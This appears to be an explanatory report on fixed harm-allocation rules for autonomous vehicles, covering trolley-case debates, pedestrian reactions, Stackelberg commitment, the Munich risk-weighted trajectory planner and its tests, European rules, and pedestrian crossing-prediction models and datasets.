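# Fixed harm-allocation rules for AI agents among people who react to them

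## The question: setting trade-offs in advance when people respond

A harm-allocation rule, set before an autonomous agent goes into service, determines how that agent trades one person's risk of harm against another's. Driverless cars are the main example, since they move at speed among people who never agreed to the trade, and most of what researchers know about such rules comes from road traffic. People watch what these cars do, form expectations and act on them, which changes the risks the rule distributes. Yet designers usually choose and test a rule as if the people around the car would carry on as before.

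A self-driving car that always stops for anyone who steps into the road favours pedestrians and seems to burden its passengers only with short delays and occasional hard stops. That estimate holds as long as pedestrians wait for a gap in traffic, which they do partly because a human driver might be drunk or distracted. In 2016 Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, asked what would happen once pedestrians could rule that out. In his model, which treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, they stop waiting. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, they need only step into the street, or act unpredictably, to force the car to stop, and Millard-Ball likened the passenger's experience to "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

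The car in this example follows its rule perfectly, and the only change is that more people walk out in front of it. Whether that causes more injuries or just slower traffic depends on factors outside the rule, such as how closely the next driver follows and whether pedestrians start doing the same with human-driven cars. Millard-Ball's result came from a model, and UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* notes that he had not yet tried walking out in front of a real car. But the setting is no longer hypothetical. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, is putting its cars into at least 15 US cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations for which they have no scripted response.

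### Agents, policies and risk

Here, an agent is a system that chooses its own actions based on what its sensors detect, without a person approving each one. Its policy is its complete plan for choosing actions, which *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) describes as a mapping from beliefs to actions. For a car, the policy gives a manoeuvre for each estimate of where things are and what they may do next. Driving is a long sequence of these choices under incomplete knowledge, because sensors have limited range, objects block the view, and the scene changes while the computer processes the last reading.

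Harm means injury or death. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected if it happens, so a 1 per cent chance of a harm rated 10 counts the same as a 10 per cent chance of a harm rated 1. Risk also depends on who estimates it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that recent motion planners minimise risk from the automated vehicle's perspective alone, which may raise the risk from the perspective of other road users (passengers, drivers, cyclists and pedestrians). In one of its examples, a car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot. The manoeuvre may be safe by the planner's estimate even though the other driver does not know the car is there.

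A harm-allocation rule is the part of a policy that determines whose risk may go up so that someone else's can go down. Designers may write it as explicit weights, or it may be implicit in a choice such as how much distance the car leaves when it passes a cyclist. Either way, the rule has to exist in advance. A human driver can decide on the spot that a rule has an exception, or that a violation is worth the fine. An automated vehicle has no driver to make that decision, so, according to *Mind the Gaps* (2025), designers have to determine the general rules of behaviour at build time.

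### What trolley cases leave out

Much of the argument about such rules has centred on the trolley case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the version for self-driving cars, a group runs into the street and the car can avoid them only by hitting a pedestrian on the pavement. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes how a team of psychologists and behavioural economists turned such dilemmas into the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people whom the car should hit. Millions of people have now answered such questions.

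Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, gives three conditions for a trolley case: a collision is unavoidable, the agent can still choose how to distribute the harm, and the agent knows for certain what each choice will bring. Roff takes further features from a list by Barbara Fried, a critic of the genre. The person choosing is an individual rather than an institution, faces the choice once, and need not consider the consequences of applying the same principle in many cases. The people on the track also cannot act. They do not know the bystander's rule, and they do not choose where to stand based on who died in earlier cases.

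Himmelreich doubts that a car will often face a crash that it can't avoid but in which it can choose the victim. If the car's systems have failed, it may be unable to avoid a crash, but it probably can't control whom it harms either. If the systems work and the car is moving slowly, it may have time to choose, but the harms are then unequal, because a pedestrian might die while a passenger driven into a wall would only be injured. At a speed that would kill the passenger too, the car has little control. Himmelreich presents this as a worry rather than a proof because it depends on engineering facts. He does not make the more common complaint that such crashes are too rare to matter. Over enough miles they will occur, and the car will respond in some way.

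Better engineering would not remove Himmelreich's other objections. People disagree deeply about whom to spare, so choosing one rule for everybody's cars is a political problem, whereas a trolley case calls for only one person's verdict. It is also unclear whether a principle that works under certainty gives any guidance when every outcome is a matter of probability. Nyholm and Smids (2016) had already argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that groups of people make the morally important decision at the planning stage, when they have time to weigh uncertain outcomes and legal responsibility, and that the car only carries out their decision in the split second before a crash.

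Himmelreich prefers to start from ordinary driving, such as the approach to a crosswalk with a poor view. One human driver's choice there makes little difference overall, but every automated car with the same program follows the same policy at every crosswalk, so small differences in caution add up to a sizeable number of injuries and deaths. Copying human drivers would not solve this, because their yielding habits vary from place to place and tend to discriminate by age, race and income. Pedestrians are also likely to treat automated cars differently from human-driven ones, and may exploit them.

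Defenders of trolley cases reply that the critics misunderstand the method. Philosophers who use these cases compare two that people judge differently and look for a principle that explains the difference, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one variable without resembling the world outside. They seldom apply a verdict about trolleys directly to cars. For example, someone may approve of diverting the trolley but object to a car mounting the pavement to hit one bystander instead of five people who ran into the road. A plausible explanation is that the pavement is a protected space, and a car should not shift risk onto a person there to spare others. The argument relies on such differences between trolleys and cars, so they don't count against it. The comparison also raises the question of how people would react. If cars swerve to save the greater number, a careful pedestrian's safety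 depends on how reckless others are, so people have less reason to be careful.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) rejects four arguments that trolley cases are irrelevant, including that the cases will not happen and that they differ morally from real collisions. By 2023, Nyholm had become less critical of the comparison and held that it is useful regardless, since even listing the differences shows what matters in the ethics of real crashes.

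Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, show how a lesson from trolley cases might apply to self-driving cars. Suppose a trolley case persuades two programmers that they should maximise the number of lives saved. One wants to devote half of the car's training data to unavoidable crashes. The other replies that this would make the car worse at everyday driving and put it into such crashes more often. If the second programmer is right, the principle requires them to leave the crash scenarios out, even though the car may then, on some very rare occasion, hit five people instead of one. They have still applied the principle correctly, but to the whole policy rather than to a single manoeuvre.

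The two camps are closer on that point than the titles of their papers suggest. Uncertainty is also less of an obstacle than the critics claim, because, as Basl and Behrends observe, a trolley case can give the switch an 80 per cent chance of working. It is harder to include people who respond to the rule. If the five know the bystander's rule and choose where to stand accordingly, the choice of track affects who will be on the tracks next time, so counting the people there now is not enough to decide which rule is better.

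### Three speeds of reaction

A reaction is a change in people's behaviour caused by what the agent does or by what they expect it to do. Reactions can take anywhere from seconds to years, so a test that captures the quick ones can miss the slow ones.

Within a single encounter, people act partly on how an automated car moves. A pedestrian may step off the kerb because the car slows down, or a driver may brake because it pulls out. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports on a planner that takes these reactions into account and minimises collective risk, counting each road user's perspective. The car drives assertively where others already regard it as low-risk, and conservatively where they would find its next action hard to predict.

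People who use a street regularly can learn over weeks or months how the cars there react to them, even though they can't see the software. According to The Register's (2016) account of Millard-Ball's study, pedestrians will either already know that automated vehicles defer to them or discover it by interacting with them. Automated cars may be able to learn this too. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball raises the possibility that they will cut in front of one another because the other can be relied on to brake. This learning makes it harder to fit a rule to data, because a log from a car's first month in a city may mostly record people who still treat it as they would a human driver, and those people may behave quite differently by the end of the year.

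Over years, the reactions extend to what people buy, how cities lay out streets and what legislators forbid. Himmelreich cites survey work by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which a majority would not use an automated vehicle that makes the decisions they consider ethically preferable. A rule that saves the most lives per crash could therefore keep buyers away and leave more conventional cars on the road. Millard-Ball sketches two opposite ways cities might respond to pedestrians who cross at will. Planners could remove crosswalks, fence the pavement and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or they could give central streets to pedestrians and move drop-offs to the edge of the district. These are scenarios, and which one a city ends up with depends on local politics. But a slow reaction can reverse a faster one, since a rule that at first lets pedestrians cross at will might eventually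 lead planners to fence them off from the street.

### Best responses, equilibrium and commitment

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, decision theory treats outcomes as "moves of nature", while game theory treats them as the result of other agents' reasoning, including their reasoning about the decision-maker. An engineer who takes pedestrian behaviour from a dataset and finds the best rule for it is doing decision theory. But pedestrians, unlike the weather, might change their behaviour in response to the rule.

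A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Two actions form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. In a leader-follower (or Stackelberg) game, one player commits to an action first, and the other sees this commitment before responding. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small example in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

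| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, player 1 does better with Up whatever player 2 does (1 against 0, or 3 against 2). Player 2 can work this out and picks Left, which gives player 2 1 rather than 0. Up and Left form the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1. If player 1 instead commits to Down before player 2 moves, player 2's best response is Right, and player 1 gets 2. Merely announcing Down would not be enough, because if player 2 chose Right, player 1 would want to switch back to Up and get 3. Player 2 would foresee that and stay on Left. The commitment therefore has to be binding, and player 2 has to see it before choosing.

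Player 1 can do better still by committing to a lottery. With a 51 per cent chance of Down and a 49 per cent chance of Up, Right remains player 2's best response, and player 1 expects 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. At even odds, player 2 is indifferent. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) sets out the usual solution concept, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Under that assumption, player 1 expects exactly 2.5.

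The same four cells show how a designer can go wrong. Let player 1 be the designer of a fleet of cars and player 2 the people on the street, and suppose that the existing cars play Down and people have settled on Right. The designer sees in the records that people always play Right, and calculates that switching to Up would raise the payoff from 2 to 3. It does at first, but then people notice and move to Left, and the designer's payoff falls to 1, below the original 2. New data would not reveal the mistake either, because Up is also the best choice against people who play Left.

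On real streets, people infer a car's policy from its behaviour, slowly and with errors. A company that can change its software whenever it likes has also made a weaker commitment than Conitzer's leader, who cannot backtrack at all. And the example's payoffs are numbers in a table, while real crashes injure people. Still, the example establishes that a designer can choose a rule correctly on the evidence, build it without a fault and end up worse off only because people responded to it. An assessment of any harm-allocation rule should therefore determine whether the rule still does what its designers chose it for once people have adjusted to it, and under what conditions their adjustment makes the rule increase total harm.

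## How a harm-allocation rule is written into a planner

A car's planning software picks a path by comparing numbers, so a harm-allocation rule has to be written as a formula. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives an early one, using the example of an oncoming bus that veers into an automated car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. For each path, the formula multiplies the severity of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so the car can pick the path with the lowest total. Goodall thought the probabilities were the hardest part technically and the severity scores the hardest part morally, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

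That formula adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that also accounts for how risk is spread. The three work at the Technical University of Munich, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper in 2023. The formulas and code are public, so readers can follow the rule from the first estimate to the final choice of path.

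### Estimating who is at risk

The planner repeats a four-step cycle ten times a second. It generates many candidate trajectories for the next two seconds, each a path with a speed at every point, and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user it has detected. It then sorts the candidates into four levels of validity and calculates a cost for every candidate in the highest level that contains any. The car follows the lowest-cost trajectory until the next cycle replaces it.

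Geisslinger and four co-authors pointed out in 2021 that a self-driving car, unlike a trolley, has no default path. Its algorithm computes every path, so staying in lane is as much a choice as swerving.

A neural network forecasts each road user's movement as a most likely path with a normal distribution around it. The planner uses this forecast to estimate the probability of a collision by calculating how likely the car is to overlap with that person or vehicle at each moment. It uses the same forecast for every candidate trajectory, so a pedestrian's expected movement is the same whether the car brakes early or keeps its speed.

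The harm estimate runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's speed. If A and B have masses m and speeds v and collide at an angle α, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

and the harm is

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

where c_area depends on the area of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records so that H matches the probability of a serious injury. They did this separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second, and the car's by less than 0.5. The model leaves out property damage and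 personal characteristics such as age and gender.

The resulting risk, R = p × H, changes along the trajectory. Successive risks of hitting the same person are not independent, so the planner takes the highest instead of adding them. Risks of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 at three moments count as 0.03. The planner treats collisions with different road users as independent, so risks of 0.02 and 0.03 combine to 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494. It calculates this combined risk only for the car itself, when it checks whether a trajectory is too risky.

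These estimates cover uncertainty about other people's movements but not errors in detecting them or in locating the car. Geisslinger (2024) develops the planner further in the dissertation *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, and adds that the normal distribution gives some probability to places where a road user cannot drive. The model therefore underestimates the chance of a collision in the places where road users can drive.

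### A ceiling on acceptable risk

A trajectory is valid only if it is physically possible, avoids any predicted collision and stays below a maximum acceptable risk. The maximum cannot be zero, because the car would then find no acceptable path and stop, which is known as the freezing robot problem. If at least one candidate trajectory is valid, the planner weighs risk against travel time and comfort. If none is valid, it minimises risk alone, even if the remaining risk exceeds the maximum.

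Geisslinger tested a risk ceiling on a simulated country road, where the car follows a slow scooter and faces heavy oncoming traffic. Without the ceiling, the penalty for driving below the target speed eventually outweighs the risk, and the car overtakes. With a ceiling of one in ten million, the car stays behind the scooter, even though the planner has no rule about overtaking. This result depends on how far ahead the planner calculates. If it covers only one second instead of two, it cannot properly assess the danger before the car starts to overtake.

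### The four terms of the risk cost

The ceiling limits how much risk the car may create, and the risk cost determines who bears it. Let R₁ to Rₙ be the risks of n road users. The first term is the average risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the Bayes principle:

B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The equality term is the average gap between two people's risks, taken over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

E = Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (n(n − 1)/2)

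The maximin term, which gives priority to the worst-off, ignores probability and counts only the greatest harm that anyone might suffer:

M = (max Hᵢ)^γ, with γ ≥ 1

Harm is at most 1, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. This keeps the term in the same range as the risks, which are usually tiny because collisions are unlikely.

The responsibility term gives less weight to people who helped to create the danger:

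S = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with 0 ≤ rᵢ < 1

A person's r rises if the potential collision lies outside the area they could reach while obeying traffic rules, as when a cyclist runs a red light. Drivers of motor vehicles always get a small r that depends on the vehicle's mass, because they bring more danger into traffic than pedestrians do. Responsibility also depends on who had room to avoid the collision, so in a rear-end crash the driver behind is responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values to future research. They hope the term will also deter people from stepping out in front of cars.

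With a weight w for each principle, the complete formula is

Risk cost = w_B B + w_E E + w_M M − (w_B / n) S

The 2022 preprint misprints the last term as a second average-risk term, but its text makes clear that responsibility belongs there. The version above comes from the dissertation. Dividing the responsibility term by n keeps the weight on each person's risk positive. Person i's risk has a weight of w_B/n in the average, and the responsibility term subtracts rᵢ times that weight. This leaves (w_B/n)(1 − rᵢ), which is always positive because rᵢ is below 1. Without the division, the remaining weight would be w_B(1/n − rᵢ). With three road users and an rᵢ of 0.5, it would be negative, so these two terms would reward the car for putting the responsible person at greater risk.

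The equality term can have the same effect on someone who has done nothing wrong. Raising the safest person's risk narrows the gap to everyone else, so each added unit of risk lowers E by 2/n while raising B by 1/n. If w_E is more than half of w_B, the two terms together favor making the safest person less safe, even if nobody else becomes safer. Geisslinger acknowledges that a planner using equality alone would choose two large, equal risks over two small, slightly unequal ones.

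### Three people and two plans

Suppose three road users are nearby and the car has two plans. Plan A exposes all three to some risk, while plan B puts all the risk on the third person. The last column adds the average and the equality term, each with a weight of 1.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average (B) | Equality (E) | B + E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.043 |
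| **Plan B** | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 |

For plan A, the three gaps are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, which average 0.013. For plan B, they are 0, 0.06 and 0.06, which average 0.040. Plan B has the lower average risk, but plan A spreads risk more equally. The planner chooses A only if w_E is more than 0.375 times w_B, as it is when the weights are equal.

The maximin term depends on how severe each harm would be, which the table does not show. Person 3's risk of 0.04 under plan A could be a 5 per cent chance of a harm of 0.8, and the 0.06 under plan B a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6. In that case the term favours plan B because its worst injury is milder, even though it puts person 3 at greater risk.

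If person 3 is crossing against a red light and has an r of 0.5, the discount lowers the average to 0.023 for plan A and 0.010 for plan B. It does not change the equality term, so plan A still wins at equal weights, 0.037 to 0.050. Plan B wins if w_E is less than half of w_B.

### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the weights should come from a consensus among all road users. As a first attempt, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions. In each, participants chose between two ways of distributing collision probability and harm between people, without knowing which of these people they would be. This follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people judge fairness best behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own position. Geisslinger then calculated the weights that best matched each participant's nine answers.

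After removing people who had answered a question in under two seconds, Geisslinger had 247 participants. On average they gave 53.5 per cent of the weight to average risk, 34.7 per cent to the maximin principle and 11.7 per cent to equality. If the maximin term is left out, a planner using these weights would choose plan B in the example above, while one using the equal weights from Geisslinger and colleagues' first simulations would choose plan A. Some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. Participants disagreed widely, and Geisslinger describes the averages as a compromise rather than a consensus. Most of the participants were men in their twenties, mainly from Germany.

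### What German and European rules require

German and European rules already exclude some choices. Geisslinger's dissertation draws on three official sources, beginning with the 20 guidelines that a German government ethics commission issued in 2017. The commission put human beings before animals and property. It rejected classifying people by characteristics such as age or gender, and ruled out offsetting one life against another or sacrificing bystanders. But it allowed designers to balance risks. According to Geisslinger, the reasoning is that nobody knows who will be hurt when the program is being written, so a program that minimises casualties could be justified if it lowers every road user's risk equally.

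The commission's guidelines are advice, but Germany also has laws on automated driving. The bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, cites the Road Traffic Act as an example of rules that protect third parties and vulnerable road users and prohibit decisions based on personal characteristics.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published another 20 recommendations in 2020. It asked developers to correct inequalities in vulnerability between road users and to manage dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk. It also recommended user choice and a culture of responsibility. An EU regulation of August 2022 turned part of this into binding requirements for fully automated vehicles. The driving system must be able to detect a collision risk and should take people's vulnerability into account. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system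 may not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also may not prioritise protecting people inside the vehicle over protecting people outside it, which appears to rule out a planner that minimises only its passengers' risk.

None of these provisions sets the weights or the maximum acceptable risk. Geisslinger considers the planner compatible with them, but it may not meet the German commission's condition that everyone's risk should fall equally. The formula does not require this, and with the survey's weights the planner can choose a plan that puts all the risk on one person.

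### Two thousand scenarios without reactions

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others are dangerous situations that researchers built by hand. The dissertation repeated the test with the survey's weights and compared the results with those of planners that use only one principle, a selfish planner that minimises only the car's own risk, and a baseline that ignores risk. The table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions, with the harm to each person or vehicle scored from 0 to 1.

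| Planner | The car | All others | Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users (included in "all others") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average risk only** | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| **Equality only** | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| **Maximin only** | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| **Survey weights** | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| **Selfish** | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| **Baseline** | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

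Even the selfish planner cuts total harm by almost half, so most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Compared with the selfish planner, the survey weights lower the total by only about 2 per cent, but they reduce harm to vulnerable road users by more than half. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car. The table suggests that more of it shifted to other road users who were not vulnerable. Harm to them rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23, while harm to the car rose by 0.51. The simulations produced few accidents, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

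The main limitation is that the other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. A driver behind, for example, would run into it rather than brake. Avoiding a collision was always up to the automated car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left out the responsibility term. The test therefore produced no results for the only part of the formula that depends on how people behave.

Fixed traffic also distorted the test of the risk ceiling. Tightening the ceiling step by step from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand reduced total harm from 14.13 to 12.00, but tightening it to one in a million raised harm to 12.73. Geisslinger explains that slowing down or stopping can cause crashes when nobody else adjusts. On a real road, the driver behind would usually brake, which would make caution safer than it is in the simulation. Pedestrians might also learn to step out in front of a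 cautious car, which would make caution less safe. The simulation includes neither reaction, so its totals could be too high or too low.

### Whether the principles fit together

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that Geisslinger and colleagues had taken some of the principles out of context, and that the principles may directly conflict in some scenarios. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both sides of a similar dispute in medical ethics. Beauchamp and Childress base medical ethics on a short list of principles, while Gert, Culver and Clouser object that such a list gives no guidance when its principles conflict.

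The maximin principle is a plausible example of the first problem. Rawls used it to judge the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives. The planner applies it to the next two seconds of driving, regardless of how unlikely the worst injury is. In Geisslinger's own example, applying the principle means choosing certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to two people over a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1 to each, although the first option has the higher total risk.

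The principles conflict, as plans A and B show, but in simulation they often led to similar paths. Geisslinger compared the trajectories that the average, equality and maximin terms would each have selected. For every pair of principles, the two trajectories were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds in some scenarios.

Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. In the dissertation, Geisslinger defends the combination on practical grounds. Each principle alone gives unacceptable answers in some cases, so the planner needs several, and the weights settle any conflict. Geisslinger adds that philosophers look for a consistent theory, while engineers try to improve on what exists. A weighted sum always produces a ranking, which answers the worry that the planner might be unable to decide. It does not show that the ranking is justified, and neither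 does the survey, which measures what people prefer. Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on self-driving cars and moral dilemmas. Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that they argue the public has to decide whom to save. Geisslinger similarly wants the weights to express a social consensus.

### Other people's view of the risk

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticizes planners that estimate risk only from the car's point of view, and this criticism also applies to the Munich planner. The paper's own planner averages two costs to get a collective cost. The egoistic cost reflects the risk to the car, given how uncertain the car is about others. The altruistic cost reflects the risk to others, given how uncertain they are about the car.

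The researchers simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Models of what other drivers expect from an automated car are still rudimentary, so the researchers set the uncertainty about these expectations by hand at a low, moderate or high level. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The purely altruistic planner performed worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective planner did.

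These percentages refer to the planner's own risk estimates, not to injuries. The other vehicles also followed fixed paths. In one scenario, the collective planner waited for a vehicle to pass before turning at a T-junction, while the egoistic planner turned in front of it. A real driver might have slowed down to let the car turn, or sped up to prevent it. The planner accounts for how well other drivers can predict the car but does not model how they would respond, so its results have the same limitation as the Munich test.

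### Learning the trade-off in training

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich formulas to train a driving agent, EthicAR, by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards through trial and error. They kept the harm model and the average, equality and maximin terms but left out responsibility. EthicAR learns a policy π that earns the highest expected reward for driving well, J(π), while keeping the expected risk cost accumulated over time, D(π), below a limit η:

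maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

Unlike the Munich ceiling, which applies to each trajectory, the limit applies to the accumulated cost. Once the expected cost is below the limit, the agent has no reason to reduce the cost further.

Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 scenarios that Waymo had recorded in US cities and tested it on 75 new ones. At the strictest limit, the ethical version posed an average risk to others of 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for an agent trained without any penalty for risk. The ethical version also had the lowest risk to the car itself, at 0.029 compared with 0.041 and 0.082. Protecting others had left the car worse off in the Munich simulations, but here it seemed to benefit both. The evidence for this is weak, because at the loosest limit the selfish version had the lower risk to the car, and the spread of the results for others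 was about as large as their average.

Training also makes part of the harm-allocation rule harder to find. Anyone can read the Munich planner's weights and recalculate a decision, but EthicAR's trade-offs depend on what the network has learned, and some of them come from the ordinary driving reward. That reward subtracts 10 points for hitting another vehicle, and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road.

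EthicAR used a neural network to predict where other vehicles would go. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin instead used the path each person actually took in the recording, with random noise added. The risk estimates therefore relied on information about people's future movements that a car in traffic would not have.

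## Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

A self-driving car has to predict where pedestrians will go. For someone standing at the kerb, it mainly has to predict whether they will step out before it passes, a task researchers call pedestrian-intent prediction. The prediction affects the collision probability in a harm-allocation formula, and therefore how much risk the planner assigns to that person.

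### From video to a probability

The usual input is a short video from a camera facing the road ahead. Software draws a box around each person in every frame and uses changes in the box to track where they are and how fast they are moving. Some models also estimate posture from joint positions, or use head direction as a sign of where the person is looking. Others add the layout of the road and pavement, and many include the car's speed. A neural network combines these inputs into a probability that the person will start to cross within a set time.

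*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a model that observes a person for 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds, and predicts whether they will cross one to two seconds later. One part forecasts the person's position and the car's speed over the next two seconds. Another draws boxes on the video images to mark the person's observed and predicted positions, and analyses the surrounding scene. A third measures the distance and direction from the person to the road, the pavement, and the largest vehicles and other pedestrians in view.

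On a consumer graphics card, the calculation takes about 0.2 seconds, not counting the detection and tracking of people. The Munich planner would run two planning cycles in that time. A version with simpler image processing takes about 0.09 seconds and is almost as accurate.

### Datasets and scores

Most of these models learn from two public datasets. JAAD (2017) has 346 video clips from North America and Europe, and PIE (2019) has six hours of driving footage, all recorded in Toronto in clear weather. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 512 of the 1,842 pedestrians in PIE cross, as do 490 of the 2,580 in the full version of JAAD. A model that always predicted "not crossing" would therefore be right for about 72 per cent of the people in PIE and 81 per cent of those in JAAD.

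Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happen, and recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicts. The table gives the results for *TrajFusionNet+*.

| Test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PIE, trained on PIE** | 93% | 86% | 88% |
| **PIE, trained on PIE without the car's speed** | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| **PIE, trained on both datasets without the car's speed** | 88% | 81% | 74% |
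| **JAAD, trained on JAAD** | 89% | 65% | 82% |
| **JAAD, trained on JAAD without the car's speed** | 88% | 61% | 84% |
| **JAAD, trained on both datasets without the car's speed** | 89% | 70% | 62% |

For every 100 real crossings in the JAAD test, the model trained on JAAD misses 18 and raises about 44 false alarms. Training on both datasets leaves the accuracy unchanged but raises the misses to 38. Landry and Akhloufi consider this combined test more realistic, because a company would not normally retrain its cars for each new environment. Another model, in *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025), also reached 89 per cent accuracy on the full JAAD dataset, with a precision of 70 per cent. It also observed people for 16 frames.

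Without the car's speed, the model misses twice as many crossings in PIE. JAAD gives only rough categories of speed, such as "moving slow", which may be why removing them makes little difference there. Someone's wish to reach the other side of the street should hardly depend on how fast a particular car is going, so if the car's speed helps this much, the model must be predicting something other than that wish.

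### Wanting to cross and crossing

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) separates intention, what a person wants to do, from action, what the person is seen to do. A person waiting for a gap in traffic still wants to get to the shop across the road. Most research on "crossing intention", including *TrajFusionNet+*, actually predicts the action.

The action label in both datasets records only whether the person crossed in front of the car with the camera. Someone who wanted to cross but waited for a fast car to pass therefore counts as not crossing, just like someone who was waiting for a friend. The original labels for what people were doing did not distinguish these cases either, since the only options were "standing" and "walking". *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) had to add "waiting".

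PIE also has a separate measure of intention. Volunteers watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, and the label is their average answer. This is an estimate by onlookers, but it allows a comparison. The percentages below come from the sample counts that Rasouli and Kotseruba report for their PIE test data.

| Speed of the car (km/h) | Samples in which the person crossed in front of it | Samples in which viewers thought the person wanted to cross |
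|---|---|---|
| **Stationary** | 79% | 88% |
| **0–5** | 47% | 74% |
| **5–10** | 28% | 74% |
| **10–20** | 10% | 66% |
| **20–30** | 7% | 73% |
| **Over 30** | 4% | 74% |

When the car was moving faster than 30 km/h, about three quarters of the samples show someone who seemed to want to cross, but only 25 of 692 show someone who then crossed in front of it. The two columns use different sets of half-second samples, and one person can appear in several, so the gap is not an exact count of people who waited. Traffic lights also explain part of the pattern, because a stationary car is often at a red light, when pedestrians would cross anyway. Even so, a model trained on the action labels can do well by learning that people rarely step in front of fast cars, without learning who wants to cross.

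A model that relies on a person's path may also predict a crossing when the person has no wish to cross. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the example of someone at a bus stop who steps onto the road to see whether the bus is coming.

People who stand still are especially hard to predict. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested PedFormer, a model from 2023, and measured its average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks likely crossings above unlikely ones. It scored 0.93 for people who were walking and 0.82 for people who were standing, partly because fewer standing people crossed, which makes a high score harder to reach. PedFormer's predictions for the same person also changed from moment to moment. Its accuracy on PIE was 91 per cent when the researchers averaged each person's predictions, but 80 per cent when all of them had to agree.

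### How pedestrians watch for signs of yielding

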